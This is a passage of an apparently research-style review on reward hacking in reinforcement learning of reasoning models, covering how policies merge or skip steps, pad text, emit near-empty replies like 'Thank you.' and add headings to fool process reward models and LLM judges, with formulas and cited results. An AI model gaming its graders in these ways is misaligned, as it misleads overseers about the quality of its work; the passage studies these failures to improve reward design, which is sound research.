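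One of their examples shows how much text can fit in a single step. The problem asks for the length of the median from Q to PR in a triangle where PQ and QR are both 34 and PR is 32. The response correctly states that this median is perpendicular to PR. Pythagoras's theorem would then give √(34² − 16²) = 30, but the response instead puts the triangle on a coordinate grid with P at (0, 34), Q at the origin and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 and PR about 46.7. It then works through the midpoint and distance formulas line by line and answers √545, or about 23.3.

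The response contains many separate calculations but no blank line, so the program treats it as one step. The classifier gives it one score, which can't show that the reasoning was sound until the policy chose the coordinates. Cheng and colleagues object to one-step outputs because a process reward model is meant to evaluate the reasoning step by step.

The example also shows that step reduction doesn't require a generative judge or a judge that sets its own step boundaries. Unlike leaving out part of the reasoning, step reduction keeps all the working and changes only how it is divided into steps.

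Policies also merge steps when the reward explicitly penalises the number of steps. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers and deducted 0.01 for each paragraph beyond the number in the shortest correct response. The policy first removed redundant steps, as intended, then began to merge several steps into one paragraph. The number of paragraphs fell while their average length rose. Any reward that depends on the number of steps has this weakness if the policy controls where the steps begin and end.

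### Why RL Tango reported no collapse

Both studies trained the same base model, with similar fine-tuning and the same batch size and KL coefficient. Zha and colleagues also used the step formula that favours fewer steps when most marks are correct. At least three differences could have protected their policy, but no experiment shows which mattered.

The most direct safeguard is the weight on the step advantage. Under GRPO it started at 0.1, half the weight in Global Step-Reward, and decayed to 0.001. In the group of four correct solutions, the ten-step solution's first-step advantage of −5.2 would contribute −0.5 at the start and −0.005 at the end. Lowering the weight works here because the program applies it after normalising. In the step-share reward, the weight was part of the reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cancel it. Zha and colleagues say they chose the decay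 to reduce the risk of reward hacking later in training.

The starting weight alone is a less convincing explanation. Training with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, started with a weight of 0.5, higher than in Global Step-Reward, and no collapse was reported there either. But REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch, so the same weight may not have the same effect.

The timing of the decay may also have helped. Zha and colleagues note that most of the policy's solutions were wrong early in training. If most step marks were incorrect too, the pooled mean was negative and the step advantage favoured more steps. By the time the mean turned positive, the decaying weight might have been too small to matter. This is speculative, because a wrong solution can still have mostly correct steps, as the 17-step example does.

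A second difference is that the judge kept learning from the policy's latest solutions. If the policy had begun writing wrong solutions as a single step, the judge would have been penalised for approving them, because its verdict was scored against the answer key. That penalty would train the judge's verdict directly but its step marks only indirectly. It also wouldn't remove the incentive to merge the steps of a correct solution, since a good judge should mark that single step correct.

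The judge's accuracy on fixed tests is probably not the reason. RL Tango's trained judge averaged an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.7 for PRM-CoT.

Its prompt may have mattered more. The program counts the tagged steps and puts the count in the prompt, with an instruction to give exactly that many marks. The judge also loses part of its layout reward if its numbering doesn't match the solution's. It should therefore give a one-step solution one mark for the entire text, instead of splitting the text and marking the first part correct. PRM-CoT's prompt gives no step count.

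The third difference is the answer key. It probably protected accuracy, because a wrong one-step solution would not have earned the outcome reward. But it can't keep the number of steps from falling, because a correct answer earns the same outcome reward whether the solution has one step or ten.

One experiment in RL Tango used a fixed judge, but it provides little evidence about step reduction. The task was to join the last letters of several words, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as both policy and judge. With the judge fixed, the policy's accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 updates and finished below that of a policy trained without a judge. Zha and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate step marks, which misled the policy until their weight had decayed. However, the prompt told the policy to write exactly one step for each word, so a policy that followed this instruction couldn't merge steps even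 if merging them would have raised its reward.

It is also possible that the number of steps fell in the main RL Tango runs without anyone reporting it. Zha and colleagues plot the policy's accuracy and the judge's F1 during training, but not the number of steps. A moderate fall would be hard to detect from accuracy alone, since merging steps needn't change the final answer. Zha and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could repeat a run with the weight held at 0.2 and record the pooled mean and the step count at each update. If the bias in the baseline is the cause, the number of steps should fall when the mean is positive and rise when it is negative.

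## Skipped steps when credit stops at the first error

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop training from reinforcing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They tried another reward built on a judge's marks, but rejected it and used a fixed penalty instead. Under the rejected reward, the policy left out some of its working, whereas a policy that packs its solution into one pair of tags still writes it all out.

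### The proportion of steps before the first error

The judge looked for the first error in each solution, and the policy's score depended on the proportion of steps before it. Ding and colleagues don't print a formula, but the natural reading is

score = g / n

where n is the number of steps and g is the number before the first error. A solution with no detected error scores 1.

The step-share reward also divides by n, but it counts correct steps wherever they occur. If only the fourth of ten steps is wrong, the step share is 0.9, while the score here is 0.3 because the six correct steps after the error don't count. One early mistake can therefore remove most of the reward.

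The policy learned to skip any step it wasn't very confident of. Its accuracy rose above the baseline's early in training, then stalled. Ding and colleagues attribute the stall to the skipped steps, but they don't publish any responses from this run. They also don't report how many steps the policy skipped or whether the reward also included a match with the known answer.

A solution by a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows what a skipped step can look like. The task is to find a + b + c for distinct numbers a, b and c. The equations x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x² + bx + c = 0 share a real root α, and x² + x + a = 0 and x² + cx + b = 0 share a real root β. The model correctly states that β = 1/α, then assumes that α = 1 because this "simplifies the algebra", and gets the right answer, −3.

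The missing argument is short. The two roots of x² + ax + 1 = 0 multiply to 1, so β is also a root of that equation. Subtracting β² + β + a = 0 from β² + aβ + 1 = 0 gives (a − 1)(β − 1) = 0. If a were 1, the first equation would have no real roots, so β must be 1, and therefore α must also be 1.

Skipping steps and packing several steps into one tag both lower the step count, so the token count distinguishes them better. Skipping also removes an argument that a reader could have checked.

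### Why the policy might omit steps instead of padding

The policy left out steps, even though padding the solution with correct steps before the error would also have raised this score. Ding and colleagues don't test why, but a small example suggests a reason.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 3,000 failed solutions from a training run, an average of 34% of the steps came before the first error. In a ten-step solution, for example, the judge might accept the first three steps and mark the fourth as the first error.

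| Change to the solution | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Add 5 filler steps at the start | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Add 10 filler steps at the start | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Add 30 filler steps at the start | 33/40 = 0.83 |
| Omit the fourth step, and the judge accepts the rest | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Omit the fourth step, and the judge marks the next one wrong | 3/9 = 0.33 |

Omitting a single step that the judge would reject can bring the score to 1, which padding never quite does. Even if the judge notices the gap, the score still rises slightly because the solution has one fewer step.

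Whether the judge would reject the step is uncertain when the policy generates the solution. Suppose the fourth step has a 50% chance of being right, and the rest of the solution is accepted if it is. Keeping the step then earns an average reward of 0.65, and omitting it earns more if the judge accepts the gap at least 48% of the time. In general, omitting a step earns more roughly when the judge is more likely to accept the gap than the step is to be right.

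A judge could easily miss a skipped step. With the error-locating prompt in *FAPO*, the judge reads the solution as numbered paragraphs and returns the number of the first one that contains an error. A missing step has no paragraph of its own, so the judge has to detect that a later paragraph doesn't follow from the earlier ones. It is unclear whether the rejected reward used this prompt.

GRPO would favour omitting a step over adding filler when both changes appear in the same group. Suppose six of eight solutions score 0.30, one adds five filler steps, and one omits the fourth step and is accepted. The six unchanged solutions get an advantage of −0.5, the padded one gets +0.5, and the one that omits a step gets +2.5.

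Padding did appear under two related rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave all the text before the first error in a wrong solution half the reward of a correct answer. The policy learned to split a large step containing an error into many short ones, which put more of its text before the error. Withholding the reward from the last part of that text substantially reduced the number of steps.

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger version, in which text before the first error started with the same advantage as a correct answer. Responses were longer than without this credit, averaging 1,959 tokens instead of 1,506, and average accuracy on mathematics was lower, at 63.98% instead of 65.66%.

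Neither reward divides by the number of steps, and both give this credit only to solutions with wrong answers. Under these rewards, omitting a doubtful step can't raise a wrong solution's credit above its fixed level, but under g/n it can raise the score to 1. This may explain why one kind of reward led models to pad their solutions and the other led them to omit steps, although the studies also used different models and judges.

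Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested a reward that gives every correct answer 1 and uses g/n only to rank wrong answers. On two base models, it averaged lower scores than GRPO with known answers (32.4% compared with 33.7%, and 35.0% compared with 36.6%). On a model already trained to follow instructions, the two were about level (43.1% compared with 42.9%). They don't report whether the models skipped any steps.

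### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Ding and colleagues use an AIME 2024 problem to illustrate how bad reasoning can reach a right answer. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

For each number a, there are 2ᵃ⁻¹ sets with a as their largest element. Writing 2,024 as a sum of distinct powers of two gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose sum is 55. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the wrong count for each a and considered only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}. None of these sets worked, but it chose {1, 2, …, 10}, which would give Bob only 1,023 sets. Those ten numbers also sum to 55, so the solution would get full credit from a ground-truth reward.

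Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a ground-truth reward, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

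*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that ground-truth rewards encourage this behaviour, because guessing an answer and checking it earns more reward than giving up, and a correct guess earns as much as a correct derivation. The steady 30% fits a weaker version of that claim, since training in this run preserved the behaviour but didn't make it more common.

### A fixed penalty for flawed reasoning

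The final version of FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) uses the known answer for the main reward and the judge only for a deduction:

R = 1, if the answer is right and the judge finds no flaw

R = 1 − λ, if the answer is right but the judge finds a flaw

R = −1, if the answer is wrong

With the default penalty of λ = 1, a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning earns 0. Whether GRPO reinforces it depends on the other solutions in the group. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight, the group size that Ding and colleagues used.

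| Sound, flawed and wrong solutions | Advantage if sound | Advantage if flawed | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5, 2 and 1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

By design, training reinforces correct answers with flawed reasoning while wrong answers outnumber soundly reasoned ones, and discourages these flawed answers once soundly reasoned ones are in the majority. In an earlier trial, treating the flawed answers as wrong from the start improved the final result but slowed early progress. Ding and colleagues conclude that a lucky or careless route to the right answer is useful to a policy that can't yet find a sound one.

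With Qwen2.5-32B as the policy, the penalty raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 51.0% with a ground-truth reward alone to 54.8%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.9% to 42.4%, and the score on a programming test, which was not part of the training, rose from 28.6% to 33.6%. With the 7B model, the penalty raised the score from 32.1 to 36.8. A larger penalty of 4/3, which makes a flawed correct answer worth −1/3, raised it to 39.6.

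The flawed share of correct answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. It fell only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing is easier. These figures come from Qwen3-32B, which also labelled the training data for FAPO's judge, so they may exclude flaws that both models overlook. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 correct answers from each policy on each benchmark by hand, and found flaws in 15 of the 60 baseline answers and 9 of the 60 FAPO answers. The sample is small, but it also shows a decrease.

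The policy's responses also became shorter than the baseline's as training went on. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the policy having fewer mistakes to correct. Shorter responses could also mean that the policy skipped steps. The lower flawed share makes this less likely, but only to the extent that the checker detects missing steps.

### What the judge's errors still allow

The fixed penalty doesn't depend on g or n, so splitting a step, merging two steps or adding filler changes the reward only if it changes whether the judge finds a flaw. A wrong answer earns −1 no matter how many correct steps come before the error, so the policy can't earn partial credit by writing only its safest steps.

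The fixed penalty also depends only on whether the judge finds a flaw, whereas the g/n score changes if the judge misplaces the first error. Models detect flaws more reliably than they locate them. Han and colleagues tested judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Given a correct reference solution, Qwen3-32B agreed with an automatic answer checker on 91 of the 100, but it placed the first error within one sentence of the human annotators' choice in only 57% of cases.

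The number of steps can still affect the reward indirectly. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1% of sound steps as errors, independently for each step. A sound 10-step solution avoids the penalty 90% of the time, but a sound 40-step solution does so only 67% of the time. These false alarms would favour shorter solutions, including ones that leave out necessary work.

FAPO's judge is fairly accurate, but it misses some flawed solutions and flags some sound ones. On a benchmark of solutions with correct answers, it caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. If the same rates held in training and 30 of every 100 solutions with correct answers were flawed, the judge would miss about three flawed solutions and wrongly penalise about four sound ones. The error rates could be higher once training has changed the policy's solutions.

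These misses leave some incentive to skip steps. If the policy can guess the right answer but can't derive it, a faulty derivation earns a reward of 0, while omitting the derivation earns 1 if the judge misses the gap. The policy could therefore learn which gaps the judge tends to miss, as it could under the rejected reward. But it can gain this way only when its final answer is right, which limits the damage to accuracy more than the damage to the reasoning.

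Undetected flaws don't always get worse with training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a policy from three starting points that each already produced some responses the grader wrongly accepted. Throughout the recorded training, the acceptance rate rose while correctness fell from one starting point, but both rose from another. Monitoring a FAPO run for skipped steps would require checking the reasoning separately, because they can't be detected by comparing the final answer with the answer key.

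## Summed step scores and near-empty answers

A policy that skips doubtful steps still writes most of a solution. But Cheng and colleagues, who traced one-step solutions to the baseline, also saw policies that only planned a solution and policies that wrote no mathematics at all. They were testing PURE, their method for training a policy on step scores. PURE's judge is a classifier that gives a step a positive score if it looks right and a negative one if it looks wrong. It was trained on solutions in which people had marked every step, and its F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, lower than PRM-CoT's.

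### Why a sum rewards extra steps

Leaving aside discounting, standard reinforcement learning credits step t of an n-step solution with its return, the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

G(t) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where rⱼ is the judge's score for step j. If every step scores 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7 and a ten-step solution earns 9. The step-share reward in the ScalePRM study could never exceed 1, but a sum has no upper limit. Any step with a score above zero increases it, even if the solution didn't need that step.

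In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The reward combined a score for a correct answer with the sum of a classifier's step scores. The policy began writing many correct but unnecessary steps, and eventually wrote steps that contained only a word or an emoji.

One of their examples asks for the tenth term of a sequence. The first five steps of the response name the stages of a solution, such as finding a formula and putting the numbers into it, but don't carry them out. The classifier scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. It scored some later one-word and emoji steps between 0.12 and 0.20, but these still added to the total, which reached 146.42. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5.

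The model's accuracy on the MATH test set was 24.90% before training and 30.58% after training with the answer reward alone. With the step scores added, it was 11.16% after the first of five passes through the training data and fell further in later passes. Gao and colleagues also took a correct solution and either added nonsense steps or repeated one of its steps. Both changes raised the summed score far above the original's, so the reward favoured repetition.

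They proposed two limits on the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score sₖ and sets any positive result to zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

Extra steps then add nothing at best. Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the answer reward already covers it. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

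With both limits, accuracy was 31.44%, less than one percentage point above training with the answer reward alone. For this model, the limits did more to prevent harm than to make step scores informative. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists the limits as protection against repetition and excessive length.

### Thinking without solving

With PURE's classifier, bad steps can lower the total, so the policy gains only from steps that the classifier scores positively. A step that describes a plan is safe because it contains little that could be wrong.

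Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-step attempt to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps discuss the approach, and the other six carry it out. The first mistake is in step 5. The table shows the classifier's scores and the resulting advantages, leaving out the baseline and the KL penalty. The last column uses PURE's rule, which relies mainly on the worst step.

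| Step | Classifier's score | Advantage with a sum | Advantage with PURE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
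| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum reinforces all three thinking steps and discourages all six solving steps. It discourages two of the solving steps despite their high classifier scores, because mistakes follow them. The policy would have earned 2.71 instead of 2.54 if it had stopped after step 3. A fully correct solution would have earned much more, but nine thinking steps would have too, with less risk of a mistake.

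A policy trained on the sum learned to do this. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, it wrote seven titled steps that listed various identities to use and ended with an instruction to add the results to get the final value. It never calculated anything or gave an answer.

### Scoring by the worst step

When researchers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest score. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training and called it min-form credit assignment. If w is the step with the lowest score, then

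G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ), if t ≤ w

G(t) = 0, if t > w

Suppose a solution has three steps and the second is wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return with a sum | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Return with the min-form | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With a sum, even the wrong step has a positive return, because the third step's score outweighs it. Adding ten filler steps at the start, each scoring 0.9, would raise the solution's total from 1.0 to 10.0. Under the min-form, the solution's return would stay at −0.5.

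PURE approximates this rule by weighting each score before the usual code adds them up:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A smaller T puts more weight on the lowest score. Training used T = 0.1, which gives a total of almost exactly −0.5 in the three-step example. The nine-step example uses T = 1, which spreads the weight more evenly.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on summed step scores, both alone and with a ground-truth reward added on a tenth of the problems. Both runs collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

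The min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 updates. With step scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 49.3%, slightly above its 48.3% with a ground-truth reward. Both figures come from the best saved checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later problems.

The min-form doesn't penalise repetition, since repeating a good step leaves the lowest score unchanged. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping some ground-truth rewards. At update 361, long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Withholding the reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

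In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded each step t with log(1 − h(t)), where h(t) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that step t is wrong if all earlier steps were right. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. No step's reward can be positive, so an extra step never increases the total.

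When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on ordinary step scores without known answers, the reward climbed while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and almost entirely repetitive. The model trained with the paper's own reward avoided this and scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.0% for PURE and 71.6% for ordinary step scores.

Making every reward negative or zero wasn't enough, however. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues used the logarithms of the ordinary scores, responses became very short and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4%. This makes sense if each step reduces the total reward, because the shortest response then loses the least. But responses also shrank when the reward was 1 − h(t), which is never negative, so the sign of the reward can't fully explain the change in length.

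### Empty answers and left-to-right scoring

When step scores were the only reward, even the min-form eventually failed. At update 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the classifier's reward rose. The policy was replying "Thank you.", wishing the reader a happy birthday, or writing nothing. Cheng and colleagues observed this in every run that relied only on the classifier.

They attribute it to the classifier scoring each step from only the problem and the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake, and a full solution could still follow, so the classifier gives it a high score.

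The min-form probably made this exploit more attractive, although Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose "Thank you." scores 0.9, and a correct ten-step solution has step scores ranging from 0.7 to 0.95. Under the min-form, the empty reply earns 0.9 and the correct solution 0.7. Under a sum, the solution would earn at least 7. The min-form therefore removes the extra reward for writing a solution along with the incentive to pad it.

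Cheng and colleagues consider the exploit inevitable with this kind of classifier. That may be too strong, because the classifier in *Linking Process to Outcome* also scores steps from left to right, and its training run remained stable. Longer training might still have produced empty answers.

Besides mixing in ground-truth rewards, Cheng and colleagues suggest generative judges as a possible fix, but they didn't test them. A generative judge can read the whole response before writing its verdict, so it has information that PURE's classifier lacks, but it still has to give a No when the answer is missing.

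### Generative judges that approve near-empty answers

Many generative judges fail to do so, as in the collapsed run from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, where the approved responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. To find out how common this was, the researchers gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses to problems from five test sets. Some responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were short phrases that might open a solution. The judges had the correct answers, so every Yes was a mistake. In the table, the worst rate is the highest for any one response on any one test set.

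| Judge | Average wrongly approved | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Even judges with low averages had serious weaknesses, and a policy needs only one response that works.

Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting near-empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low error rates and good accuracy on ordinary responses, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models approved more near-empty answers. Asking for a written rationale and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help either. It lowered the average approval rate for near-empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9% with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% with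 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, the root cause is that the judge solves the problem itself instead of assessing the response. It might then find that its own answer matches the correct one and write Yes. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer. The average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so there must be other causes.

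The same paper describes a judge retrained to reject such responses. The researchers started with 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 cut off after the first sentence, which is usually just a statement of what the solution will do. They labelled the cut-off responses No and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The new judge wrongly approved near-empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of the ten test responses had appeared in the added examples. Its agreement with human graders remained high.

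Most of this improvement may have come from ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 responses alone, had an average rate of 1.1%. But its worst rate was 11.5%, so the added examples helped most where this judge's rate was still high.

### Fine-tuned and newer judges

Fine-tuning a judge can also make it easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Lyu and colleagues) compares a fine-tuned judge that a policy had already exploited with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it approved two of the near-empty responses on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37%, respectively, for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

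By contrast, a small classifier called xVerify approved each of the 14 near-empty or otherwise worthless responses on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. Unlike PURE's classifier, it judges a finished answer against a known one. PURE's empty answers are therefore better evidence against scoring steps before the response ends than against classifiers in general.

Some newer generative judges are much harder to fool. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, approved one of the 14 responses on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest on none. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also released in 2026, approved essentially only one of the responses, but often enough for Lyu and colleagues to include it in their training experiments. Both judges had the correct answers, so these results may not apply to judges without them, such as those in the ScalePRM study.

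A judge's weakness also has no effect on training unless the policy produces responses that exploit it. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from Lyu and colleagues' original policy matched any of the 14 patterns. In three training runs without worthless responses added to the fine-tuning data, the policy never exploited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable of the four main judges.

PURE's policy learned to write empty answers without such help, possibly because it had more chances to discover them. It had generated about 138,000 responses by update 270, compared with 76,800 in a full run by Lyu and colleagues. The type of reward may also matter, since a classifier's score can rise a little with each small change towards safer text.

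## Padding and presentation outside mathematics

Rahman and colleagues tested their judges only on mathematics, where a solution has steps to count and one final answer. Researchers also use judges to train models on free-text tasks, such as writing instructions, answering factual questions and criticising other models' responses. In three cases from 2026, policies trained on these tasks learned to write more, or to lay out text differently, without a matching improvement in quality.

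Padding can raise a reward by exploiting a judge's bias or the reward formula itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, where the bias includes a preference for long answers. If padding works through this bias, an unbiased judge would remove the incentive. But the formula for the step-share reward, for example, would favour splitting correct steps even if the judge made no mistakes.

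### Longer instructions with a fixed number of steps

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on 14 topics, including food, law and electronics. The policy receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps in the original procedure. One example in the prompt asks for exactly three steps to stop a door from slamming by putting a rubber band over the latch.

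The judge is an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GPT-5's verdicts. It compares the instructions with the original procedure and looks for critical failures, which are problems that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For example, instructions for selling a share of a flat fail if they omit the 30-day wait for the co-owners' response. On 200 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

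The policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds no critical failure, another 1 for following a rule about the steps, and up to 1 more for staying close to the original's length. Chang and colleagues also did preliminary runs without the length reward. The table shows the percentage of instructions that passed the judge, with their average length relative to the original in brackets.

| Policy | Before training | With length reward | Without length reward |
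|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (1.01) | 54.4 (1.34) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (1.00) | 67.0 (1.53) |

Before these runs, Chang and colleagues had already found that rewriting a procedure more wordily could raise its score from the judge, even when they tried not to add information. They also analysed instructions from seven existing models and found that, with the topic, number of steps and number of resources held constant, each extra percentage point of relative length multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015.

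That figure roughly predicts the results in the table. Qwen3-8B's instructions were 53 percentage points longer without the length reward, which would multiply the odds by 1.015⁵³, or about 2.2. This would raise the pass rate from 48.6% to about 68%, and the actual rate was 67.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives about 56%, compared with an actual 54.4%.

Length could therefore account for nearly all of the difference, but some of the extra text may have been useful. Instructions for glazed nuts failed because they left out cooking times and heat settings, and a policy that adds such details writes longer but more useful steps. Chang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as length gaming, but they don't report how people or other judges rated the longer instructions. They did have other judges score the runs with the length reward. Qwen3-8B gained 8.8 points according to GPT-5,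 8.0 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.1 according to the training judge, so most of that improvement was not specific to one judge.

The length reward depends on r, the length of the instructions divided by the length of the original:

length reward = 1, if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2

length reward = exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8), otherwise

The length reward is only 0.13 at r = 1.53. Writing at that length loses 0.87, so it increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 87 percentage points. Instructions up to 20% longer than the original lose no reward, yet the average length stayed almost exactly the same as the original's, possibly because lengths vary and a policy averaging r = 1.2 would often exceed the limit.

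### What a required step count prevents

The step rule requires the policy to number its steps consecutively from 1 and write exactly as many as the prompt requests. In mathematics, the ScalePRM policies could choose the number of steps, and both step inflation and step reduction depended on that choice. If every solution in a group must have eight steps, a policy can't raise or lower its step count without breaking the rule.

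Breaking the rule lowers the reward by 1, the same amount as failing the judge. If length is ignored, a policy that uses a different number of steps can at best break even, and only if the change raises its chance of passing from 0 to 100%. The rule therefore works even though the program adds its reward to the others instead of setting the whole reward to zero, as Rahman and colleagues' format check does.

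Even when the number of steps is fixed, the policy can still choose what goes into each one. Suppose a ten-step solution has three wrong steps. If the policy merges two of the wrong steps and splits a correct one, the solution still has ten steps but only two are wrong, so a reward equal to the share of correct steps would rise from 70% to 80%. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge gives one verdict on the whole procedure.

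The policy can also make each step longer. The original procedures average 97 tokens, or about 12 per step if there are eight steps. Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 149 tokens, which would be about 19 per step with eight steps. The step rule apparently still applied in those runs, which would explain why the policy lengthened its steps instead of adding new ones.

The rule also depends on knowing the right number of steps. Chang and colleagues take this number from the original procedure, but a mathematics problem can have good solutions with five steps or fifteen. A count copied from one solution would penalise good solutions of other lengths, and could force the policy to pad or compress its work.

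The longer instructions resemble step inflation, but the reward formula doesn't favour extra text, so padding raises the reward only by making the judge more likely to approve. A judge that ignored length would remove this incentive, but the step-share formula would still reward splitting steps.

### Headings and invented context in factual answers

A judge can also favour an answer for how it looks. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident during a comparison of four models, each trained with GRPO on four mixes of tasks. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o received the known answer and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reward was 1 for a response graded correct and 0 otherwise.

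Su also had GPT-4o grade the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. Accuracy stayed near 5% for about 400 updates, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught a small model so many unrelated facts, so Su checked whether the responses contained the known answer or its main words.

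GPT-4o approved 5.3% of the policy's responses to 150 SimpleQA questions before training and 31.3% at the end. The share of all responses that contained the known answer went from 8.0% to 6.7%, so the policy had become no more accurate. At the end of training, 85% of the approved responses did not contain the answer. The post's opening summary wrongly gives 6.7% as the share of approved responses that did. Su doesn't explain why the training curve reached 95% when the final check found only 31.3%.

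Word matching misses correct answers that are phrased differently. But the policy's responses had become much longer, which should have made accidental matches more likely. Random variation in the grading wasn't the cause either, because when GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, it approved 33.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

The policy had adopted headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings and 55% had invented context sections. In every other run, at most 22% had headings and at most 13% had invented context sections.

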